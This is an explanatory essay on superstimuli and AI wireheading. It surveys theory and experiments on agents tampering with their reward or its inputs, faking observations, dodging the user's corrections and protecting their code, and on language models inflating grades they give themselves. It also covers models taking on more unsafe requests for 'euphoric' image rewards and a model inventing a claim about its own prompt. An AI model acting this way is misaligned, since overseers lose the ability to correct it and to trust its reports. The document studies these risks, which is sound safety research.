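A simple simulation shows how a product could gain by satisfying people less. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates an agent that wanders around a grid looking for squares that meet its needs, such as shelter or company. The agent goes to the most attractive square it knows and stays until the need is met. Lehman then adds squares that look more attractive as sources of company but meet the need more slowly. If the agent is 20 units short of company and loses 1 unit at every step, an ordinary square that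 gives 5 units per step fills the gap in 5 steps, while an engineered square that gives 2 takes 20. A designer who measures success by time spent would rate the engineered square four times better.

Lehman builds the gap between attraction and benefit into the simulation, so the simulation can't show that real feeds work this way. People may also stay on services they say they dislike because their friends are there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for a month. On average, they wanted about $59 to leave on their own, but would pay about $28 to leave if everyone else at their university left too. A social trap like this could keep people on TikTok even if its videos aren't supernormal.

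### What would count against the label

Almost any successful product can be called a superstimulus, because someone can think of an ancestral need that it might exaggerate and then cite its success as proof. The LessWrong definition makes this problem worse because it includes only inventions that both satisfy a desire better than anything in the ancestral environment and damage survival, reproduction or some other important goal. Superstimuli are always harmful under this definition only because it excludes the harmless ones.

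Someone who calls a product a superstimulus should say which feature is exaggerated and which natural object it exaggerates, without mentioning sales. The claim can then be tested, because toning down the feature should make the product less attractive if that feature is responsible. When Ross-Smith gave chicks a long, thin, red bill without the white stripes, they pecked at it 14 times in half a minute, compared with 22 for the complete rod. A similar test might remove a game's rising score and change nothing else. If people played just as much, the score would not be a superstimulus.

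The label would also fit less well if people preferred the natural version when both cost the same and took the same effort, or if they stopped using the artificial one when their friends did. By these standards, giant eggs easily qualify. There is a good case for flattering chatbots, because they agree with people more than people agree with one another. Beer bottles are doubtful until someone tests whether male beetles choose them over females. Some ultra-processed foods are probably superstimuli, but the hospital trial doesn't show that this made people overeat.

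Even a clear superstimulus need not be bad for anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake", on the theory that it stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. A caricature of Richard Nixon can look more like Nixon than a photograph does, which *Extreme Function* explains as peak shift. Novels contain more danger and passion than most readers will ever meet. These things depart from what selection favoured, but so does contraception, and that is no objection to any of them. A superstimulus is harmful only if it does something worse than exaggerate, such as crowding out what a person needs. Someone who reads thrillers loses nothing by it if they still see their friends, but may lose a good deal if they stop seeing them in order to read.

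Some gulls may have evolved an exaggerated signal that is useful to their chicks. Chicks peck more at a model whose red spot has an extra ring around it, and adults of a few species, including the California gull, have a black stripe beside the spot. The stripes evolved after the spots, and Ross-Smith suggests that they spread because they helped chicks to feed.

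## Which designs of artificial agent would seize their own reward

An engineer can decide what an artificial agent pursues, and whether a capable agent would take over its own reward depends largely on that decision. Two equally intelligent agents with the same opportunity may behave quite differently if one tries to raise its reward signal and the other tries to bring about what the signal should measure.

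### The chess robot and its counter

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a chess-playing robot with a register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is the number in that register, the robot doesn't need to play chess, because a small sub-program can increase the number directly. Omohundro likens this to a rat pressing its lever, and says the problem goes away if the utility function refers to what the designer wants to happen in the world.

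An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the robot can spend an evening playing chess, editing the counter, or rewriting its utility function so that every outcome scores 5,000. The last column of the table assumes that the original utility function counted games won.

| Plan | Games won | Counter | What the utility function reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 10 | 10 | 10 |
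| Edit the counter | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rewrite the utility function | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

A robot that maximises the number on its counter edits the counter, and one that maximises whatever its utility function will report at the end of the evening rewrites the function. A robot that instead scores each plan's predicted outcome with its present function, which counts games won, gives 10 to playing chess and 0 to editing the counter or rewriting the function, so it plays chess. It may predict that the rewritten function would award 5,000, but this doesn't raise the plan's score under its present function.

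An agent can use its present function and still seize its own reward. The robot that edits its counter does this, because its present function is about the counter. Tyler therefore says that an agent must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and that those goals must accurately represent what the designer wants. Tyler thinks the second requirement causes most of the trouble.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions to the rule that agents protect their utility functions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might gain by openly acquiring a desire for revenge, to deter others from harming it.

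A designer could also try to block the agent's access to the counter. Africa and Ting say that preventing wireheading, unlike preventing ordinary reward hacking, requires architectures in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals. Omohundro doubts that barriers would last, because a capable agent would treat them as problems to solve. An agent designed to be averse to changing its own code might build another agent to do it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely either. Much of the theoretical work is therefore aimed at removing the agent's motive for tampering rather than the opportunity.

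### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent have a motive to seize their own reward. Their agents resemble AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for working out what a perfect reward maximiser would do. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

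Ring and Orseau put a device between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through this delusion box, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that shows whatever the agent likes. They considered four agents that differ mainly in what earns them utility:

| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
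|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Learning as much as it can about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

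Let *p* be the probability a reinforcement-learning agent gives to the box being real, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent would get full reward if the box weren't real. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). It needs to be about 71 percent sure that the box is real if honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, and about 95 percent sure if honest work brings 0.95. Exploration can make the agent that sure, so doing well at the task only delays its switch to the box.

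The goal-seeking agent prefers the fastest route to its goal, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If it can fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to do the job, faking is worth 1/8 and doing the job is worth 1/1,024. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to fake its observations, because the box can only show it what the agent itself has put there, which teaches it nothing about the world outside.

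These arguments are mostly informal, but they are persuasive for agents whose goals depend only on what they observe. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would avoid delusion, but it has a major drawback. It would only investigate, and people usually want a machine to get something done.

A deluded agent could still be harmful. Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code intact, because it can collect the maximum reward as long as it survives intact. It can also falsify its reward without changing its other observations, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see and so risk missing a threat.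 Tyler similarly argues that heroin addicts may turn to crime because their pleasure still costs money.

### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent's utility needn't depend on its observations alone. He gives the example of his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote. Their happiness mattered to him, and his mental model of the house made him confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A faked view of happy dogs would be no use to him, because he would know it was no evidence about the real ones.

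Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from that model. In one of his examples, the world contains the equivalent of a switch that can change only every fourth step, when it is set to on or off at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the switch, and 0 otherwise. The agent also has a delusion box.

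An agent that keeps watching the switch guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the box, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The box would let it see a perfect score, but the agent leaves it alone because its utility depends on where its model places the switch, and the model includes the fact that the box falsifies what the agent sees.

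Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast between the two designs into formulas. Let *a* be an action, *s* a state of the world that might follow, *r* the reward the agent would observe there, and *u*(*s*) the utility of the state. Then the value of the action is

for a reward agent: Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *P*(*r* | *s*) *r*

for a utility agent: Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

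The reward agent adds up the rewards it might observe, each weighted by its probability. The utility agent adds up the utility of every state that might follow, and its formula doesn't include the reward. Over a longer period, the reward agent totals the rewards it receives at each step, while Hibbard's agent totals the utility of the states it infers from its whole history.

Suppose a win at chess is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent would win 60 percent of its games and lose the rest. Playing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under both formulas. Suppose the agent could also forfeit the game and fix its sensor to report 1. This plan is worth 1 to the reward agent but −1 to the utility agent. Everitt and Hutter compare the two to people facing Nozick's experience machine, and say the reward agent would enter it and the utility agent would not.

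*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that a best policy exists, but somebody still has to choose the utility function.

Hibbard acknowledges that his reply rests on two examples rather than a general proof, and that it relies on the world being somewhat unpredictable. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn the pattern, stop looking, and lose nothing by deceiving itself afterwards. Hibbard proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function, but the proof applies equally to an agent that wants reward, which would go on wanting it. His reply also requires the agent to have an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers that a bad model causes simpler disasters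 than wireheading, such as shooting yourself because you mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between a robot that rewrites its utility function and one that fakes what it sees. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that turns information about the world into reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it found a bug that made its GPS receiver show it at its destination, and then stopped driving.

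Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two squares on the grid let the agent change these rewards itself. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1, then pushes them all into the goal area.

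Their main remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Θₜ denotes the function's settings at step *t*. At step *k*, an ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state *S*ₜ by the settings in force at the time. The modified agent tries to maximise the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state by the settings at step *k*, so changing later settings no longer raises the score directly.

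The agent's current reward function may be wrong. An agent that scores plans by that function and also foresees how a correction would change its behaviour will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because its current function gives a low score to a future spent collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the squares that change its reward function, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

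This is neat, although it makes the agent plan on a false assumption and gives it no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) offers a clear principle, which is attractive because nobody has to guess which agents are safe. But the principle has conditions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read the reward function, an agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate, much as Shulman's agent acquires a taste for revenge.

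An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still feed that function false inputs. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, taping pictures of diamonds to the lens scores well under that function. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs instead of the image. The reward function then has to read those beliefs correctly. An agent might record 90 percent confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), but record it as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A reward function written for the old format would then reward the opposite of what it should.

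### Learning what the reward is about

Writing a utility function for "make people happy" is harder than writing one for chess. *Learning What to Value* (2011), by Daniel Dewey, argues that reward maximisation doesn't match human goals, and examines agents that are uncertain about their utility function and learn it from experience.

Such an agent may have a motive to influence what it learns. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, Dewey's agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would consider probable if that future came about. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the attic cleared or the lawn mown. It is bad at clearing attics, so it can achieve a value of only 2 if the owner wants the attic cleared, but 9 if the owner wants the lawn mown. If it asks a fair question, it expects an average value of (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. If it asks a leading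 question that always gets the answer "the lawn", and believes the answer, it expects 9. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies when agents have this incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning addresses the same problem with a version of a principle Armstrong had suggested. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. That alone achieves nothing, because the agent could set its sensor to always report 1 and treat the report as evidence that the resulting state is worth 1. So they allow the agent to take an action only if the probability it assigns to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about value. If it believes a chess position is equally likely to be a win or a loss, it should expect a reading of 1 half the time. Tampering with the sensor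 would make it expect a reading of 1 every time, so the constraint forbids it.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Your estimate of whether there is any should change when you see milk, not when you decide to look. Similarly, the household robot could ask its fair question but not the leading one. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that finding a robust way to give the agent suitable starting beliefs about value is still an open problem.

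This design is close to the view that pleasure is a signal of value. De Font Reaulx applies the same idea to minds in general, comparing reward to the light that reaches the eye. Light is evidence of how far away an object is, and reward is evidence of how valuable something is, so manufactured reward is like an optical illusion. The comparison explains how an agent could receive a huge reward and still discount it, but an engineer can't use it to work out what the evidence should be about.

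### The thermometers in liquid nitrogen

Tyler uses the example of a machine meant to cool the planet to show how hard it is to give a machine a goal about the world rather than about its sensors. Its designers give it a set of thermometers and tell it to minimise their readings. The machine puts the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, which is at about −196 °C. Having it judge its actions by its current goals doesn't help, since its current goal is low readings. To do the job, it would need to understand what temperature is, how a thermometer measures it, and that its goal refers to the temperature of the planet.

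Hibbard's method would have the designers describe temperature and leave the agent to find whatever matches the description in its model. But the description could match the wrong thing. If the agent picked out "the temperature of the air around the thermometers", its goal would be about the world, but it could achieve that goal by refrigerating a few weather stations, without falsifying any readings or cooling the planet. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods stop tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward.

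An agent that learns its values from people might change them until they are easy to please, much as an agent might tamper with a thermometer. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If those are the values they held before the agent acted, this protects them just as judging by earlier desires protects the musician from her surgeon. Both approaches also disregard the changes of mind that people sometimes have for good reasons.

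Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe a more general problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, and leave it to work out what satisfied them. The agent might conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". This theory and the one the designers intended fit every past reward equally well. The agent's starting assumptions could still lead it to prefer the designers' theory, but then safety would depend on assumptions that the evidence cannot check.

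### A drug the agent has never tried

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, thinks that merely knowing about a reward button wouldn't make such an AI a wirehead. In *Reward button alignment*, he compares the button to an addictive drug. People get addicted by taking a drug rather than just hearing about it, and an agent would need a few "hits" of the button before it wanted more. Until then, it judges whether to press the button by values that the button hasn't yet changed.

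Suppose an agent gives its present project a stored value of 8 and the button a stored value of 0, although pressing the button would yield a reward of 50. If the agent plans by stored values, it ignores the button at first. If each press closes a tenth of the gap between stored value and reward, one press raises the button's value to 5 and a second raises it to 9.5, after which the agent prefers the button to its project. Whether this agent seizes its reward therefore depends on how many times it has already pressed the button, and an agent that explores at random might press it by accident.

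Hibbard gives similar reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

A reader of another of Byrnes's essays, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, replied that this protects bad values as well as good ones. If an agent has learned to want "a moon" and currently counts a piece of paper as one, it will turn down any offer that reduces its chance of getting the paper. The shallow value survives because the agent judges the offer by its present values. This is a good objection, because Byrnes's argument explains why an agent might keep the values it has, but those values could already be a kind of wireheading. The agent also has to value the right step in the chain of causes that leads to its reward. An agent that cares about pictures of a clean room is too easily satisfied, while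 one that cares about the current in the wire behind the button will want to cut into the wall.

### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner questioned the assumption, common in this literature, that an agent trained with reward will end up wanting reward. In the training methods he had in mind, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot need not think about the reward at all. If it later works out that pressing a button would reward it, it can also predict that it would then stop clearing rubbish. Since clearing rubbish is what it now pursues, it has a reason not to press the button. Evolution is a precedent for this, since it selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care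 about food and friends.

Turner does not deny that machines exploit loopholes in their tasks. But when a program finds an unintended way to score well on a test, that doesn't show that it values the score for its own sake.

One reply is that the argument depends on how the agent learns. AIXI is defined to maximize reward, and an agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the highest will press the button as soon as it understands what the button does, even if it has never received the button's reward. In the example above, such an agent would compare 50 with 8 on the first day. Byrnes's defence also fails for this agent. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

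Cohen and colleagues' argument also counts against Turner, but only for agents that try to work out what reward depends on in order to get more of it. Turner can answer that a robot with strengthened rubbish-clearing habits isn't trying to do this.

Turner had reasoned that an agent would acquire other values long before it learned what reward was, as children do. But language models read about reward and reward-seeking machines before they are trained with reward, so that training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that reward-seeking is inevitable than to rule it out.

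Most of the theory, from the delusion box to the current reward function, is about which plan scores best. Real learning agents don't always find the highest-scoring plan, and Metoyer reports that a standard learner started wireheading even though doing so did not raise its score.

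## Experiments on artificial agents that can trigger their own reward

Some researchers hope that a reward with a fixed maximum is safe, because an agent can't gain much by cheating. Metoyer tested this with agents on a small grid. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success was nearly 1 if the agent finished quickly and less if it finished slowly. The agent also had three needs that grew at every step. One was relieved by seeing a new view, another by picking something up, and the third by opening or closing a door, so relieving them could lead the agent towards the goal.

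In some runs the agent could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. This is a form of input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input.

### Why total relief stops at 0.75

Each need is a number between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's drive, *D*, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The reward for relief at step *t* is the amount by which drive falls:

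*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁

When the needs grow, drive rises and this reward is negative. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … = *D*₀ − *D*(end)

Drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the agent presses the reset on its first step and earns 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, each is 0.1 after 16 steps and drive is 0.03, so the agent has lost 0.03. A second press earns back that 0.03 and brings the total to 0.75 again. Each later press also recovers only what the agent has lost since the previous one.

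Solving the task adds almost 1 to this. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent that used the reset once or twice and also reached the goal could always earn at least 1.46. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On a simplified grid, the best plan used the reset once or twice, but this added less than 0.05 to what the agent could earn without it. An agent that perfectly maximised this reward would therefore tamper a little and still solve the task.

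### What the agents learned instead

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each setting had 20 runs of 2 million steps. In some settings, PPO also rescaled its estimate of how good each action was by comparing it with the other estimates in the same small batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time near the end of training.

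| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Runs solved with the reset | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and ball | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the door task, agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The relief reward did not cause the failures. With rescaling on, agents solved 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, 20 when relief for slowly growing needs was added, and 1 when the reset was added as well.

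These agents behaved differently from the rat pressing its lever thousands of times that "wireheading" brings to mind. They had seven actions, so an agent choosing at random would press the reset on about 14 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 percent when needs grew faster. Their choices were close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum relief. Metoyer's more cautious description is that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted how often it pressed the reset according to how fast the needs grew.

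So this was a failure of learning, not an agent finding the best way to maximise its reward. Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which probably earns it most of the available relief before it has learned anything. Relief also arrives often and immediately, while an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal. The training records fit this account. Of the 80 door runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, and half had reached it within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to get there. The rest apparently got there by luck and didn't learn from it.

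Metoyer did not vary the PPO setting that encourages random behaviour. The agents that failed were behaving almost at random, so a different value might have changed the result.

### A price on the reset

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press, using the slow-growing needs and rescaling. Agents solved 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. On the simplified grid, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty passes about 0.011, so 0.1 was well above the benefit of a press. Agents with a penalty of 0.1 still learned more slowly than agents with no reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs they pressed it at least once per episode on average.

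Penalizing an agent for tampering with its reward is a simple remedy, but a designer can do this only if they know how the agent might tamper and can detect each attempt. A designer who knew that much could often make the tampering impossible instead.

Metoyer had predicted that the penalty of 0.1 would fail, with agents succeeding in only 3 of 20 runs and continuing to tamper in the other 17. Metoyer fixed the predictions before each of the study's four main rounds, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses.

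Several of the failures concern farming, in which an agent repeatedly drops and picks up a key. In the door task without a reset, farming became more common as needs grew faster, from none of 20 runs at a rate of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer predicted the same pattern in the second task, including farming in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest rate, but no runs were farming by the end of training. A formula for how tempting farming should be also failed. It implied that making the agent care less about later rewards would nearly eliminate farming, but 7 of 10 runs farmed, as many as before.

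Another hypothesis was that agents get stuck in farming before they discover the goal. Metoyer tested this by starting some agents in the goal room early in training. If the hypothesis were right, at most 4 of 20 runs should have shown farming, but 10 did, compared with 9 of 20 without the early starts in the goal room.

Farming didn't benefit the agents either. Those that farmed at the fastest rate earned between −1.54 and −1.27 in relief per episode, because they kept one need low while the other two rose to near their maximum. In both farming and tampering, solving the task would have earned more reward, but the agents did something else. These results come from one learning method in two small grid worlds, but they show that knowing which behaviour earns the most reward isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn.

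### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting studied a case in which cheating is the best way to get reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside measure of the answer's quality determined the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

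If a model can always give itself a grade of 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, it loses at least 0.8 in reward each round it works honestly. Africa and Ting prove that planning further ahead doesn't change this, because the model can also give itself a 1 in every later round, so honest work now can't raise its later rewards.

Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade set the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. For summaries, Llama's reward rose to around 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

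The figure of 0.92 overstates the effect of reward, because models in the honest condition also inflated their grades for summaries, by about 0.55. Only the remaining 0.37 or so comes from letting the grade set the reward. Some of the 0.55 may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, rather than from overconfidence. ROUGE counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. The arithmetic and film-review results don't have this problem, and there models in the honest condition inflated their grades almost not at all, or even graded themselves too low.

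Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But good work earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and nothing in the training made it stop.

The results also don't show that either model wanted reward. The training method makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a high reward, and in the selfgrade condition a high grade always came with a high reward. Grades would rise even if the model didn't know what they were for, which fits Alex Turner's view that reward strengthens behaviour without necessarily becoming a goal. Africa and Ting warn that a model which understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they didn't affect its reward,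 for instance to persuade people to deploy it, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Pictures that models prefer to a cure for cancer

Other researchers have looked for machine superstimuli, inputs that a model prefers to anything it would ordinarily encounter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, published in April 2026, calls such inputs "euphorics". Finding them required a way to measure what models prefer. The paper studies what it calls functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The study covered 56 language models, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #72*.

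A walk-through of the paper, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), describes how researchers asked a model to choose between many pairs of experiences, such as helping someone write a medical school acceptance letter or helping someone fake an insurance claim. They then calculated the set of scores, one for each experience, that best explained the choices. They also asked models to rate experiences directly and gave them a tool for ending a conversation. The measures agreed more closely in larger models, and models ended conversations more often when the experience had a very low score.

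The scores have a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, hearing a user's good news scored +2.30, coding +0.70 and tedious work −0.33. Talking to a user in crisis scored −1.34, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, scored −1.63. The paper suggests that the low jailbreak score may come from safety training, which repeatedly teaches models to refuse jailbreaks.

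To make a euphoric image, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps, each time in the direction that raised the model's preference for the image. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the preference score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. The resulting images look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces or a Buddha in a garden.

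The researchers then asked models to rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions of events. The models ranked the euphoric images above at least 97 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The Center for AI Safety also used reinforcement learning to write euphoric text. One example lists sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand. In contrived tests, models chose such text over saving a human life.

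To test whether exposure changed what models chose, the researchers offered them four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive natural images, one to unattractive natural images, and one to images optimised to be as unpleasant as possible. Each model had to try every option once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

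The model's repeated choice of the euphoric option is not enough to show the human-like level of addiction that Gioino (2026) describes in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. The model gave up nothing by choosing it, and anyone who tries four coffee machines will keep going back to the one with the best coffee. Addiction would mean continuing to choose the euphoric option even when that meant giving up something else the model normally pursues. Another experiment comes closer to testing that by offering models euphoric images as a reward for carrying out unsafe requests. The offer increased compliance, usually by less than 5 percentage points and rarely by more than 10.

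It is unclear whether these images are superstimuli. They beat the best natural images in a direct comparison, which nobody has shown for the beetles' beer bottles, but it is hard to say what they exaggerate. An image made for one model also has little or no effect on another, which suggests that it exploits a quirk of the model it was made for. Tinbergen's red rod, by contrast, worked on gull chicks in general and even on a related species. The text is more like candy than the images are, because it packs many recognisably pleasant things into a few lines.

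The researchers optimised the images only for preference, yet other measures changed too. One model's rating of its own wellbeing rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its answers to open questions became more cheerful. Its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same. The Center for AI Safety takes these changes as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying property. That may be right, but the changes could also come from language models' general tendency to continue in the tone of what they have just been given. If a model processes an image as kittens and smiling faces, we would expect it to write cheerful text afterwards.

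### Models told to make themselves happier

A model could also change its own instructions instead of waiting for a pleasant input. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations and adopt it, or declare that no more changes were needed. In one condition, the model had to create a happier version of itself and define happiness for itself. In the others, it had either no goal or the goal of becoming better.

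Each model was run three times in each condition, usually with a limit of 20 versions per run. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

| Model | No goal | Become happier | Become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

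The middle column doesn't stand out, except perhaps for GPT-5.1, so the results don't suggest that models generally find the chance to increase their own happiness irresistible. GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no goal and never stopped when it was pursuing happiness. Its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 as it added more and more explicit permission to have positive inner states. The two Claude models always stopped, usually within a few versions. With only three runs in each cell, small differences mean little.

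This is more like altering the evaluator than wireheading in the strict sense, because no reward depended on the outcome. The model had only its own judgement of whether the alteration had worked, and one of Claude Opus's test conversations shows how unreliable that judgement can be. When asked what it would change about its instructions, the candidate version complained that the word "sycophancy" came up too often. The tester pointed out that the word wasn't in the instructions, and the candidate admitted that it had made this up. If a model can be wrong about the words in its own prompt, it could easily be wrong about whether a new prompt has made it happier.

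### What the measurements say about feeling

The Center for AI Safety doesn't claim that today's models are conscious, and Richard Ren, who co-wrote the study, told Gioino that the question is deeply uncertain. Developers train models to sound helpful and emotionally appropriate, so a model that sounds grateful when thanked may only be good at producing such replies. Ren answers that models also show traits that, as far as he knows, no laboratory trains them to have, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. But people have that preference too, and models learn from what people write, so this isn't strong evidence of anything deeper.

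The philosopher Jeff Sebo, also speaking to Gioino, raises the possibility that the system is playing a character and expressing what a helpful assistant would feel. In that case, the preference for sunlight and fresh bread might belong to the character, and something quite different might be good or bad for the system behind it, if anything is. Sebo thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

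*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports and tries to answer a more general criticism from Xiao and colleagues, who argue that the same training produces both a model and the signs by which researchers judge its welfare. Ordinary development decisions can therefore create or remove those signs. Developers who overestimate what a model can do will eventually see it fail at real work, but no comparable failure would reveal that a welfare measure was wrong.

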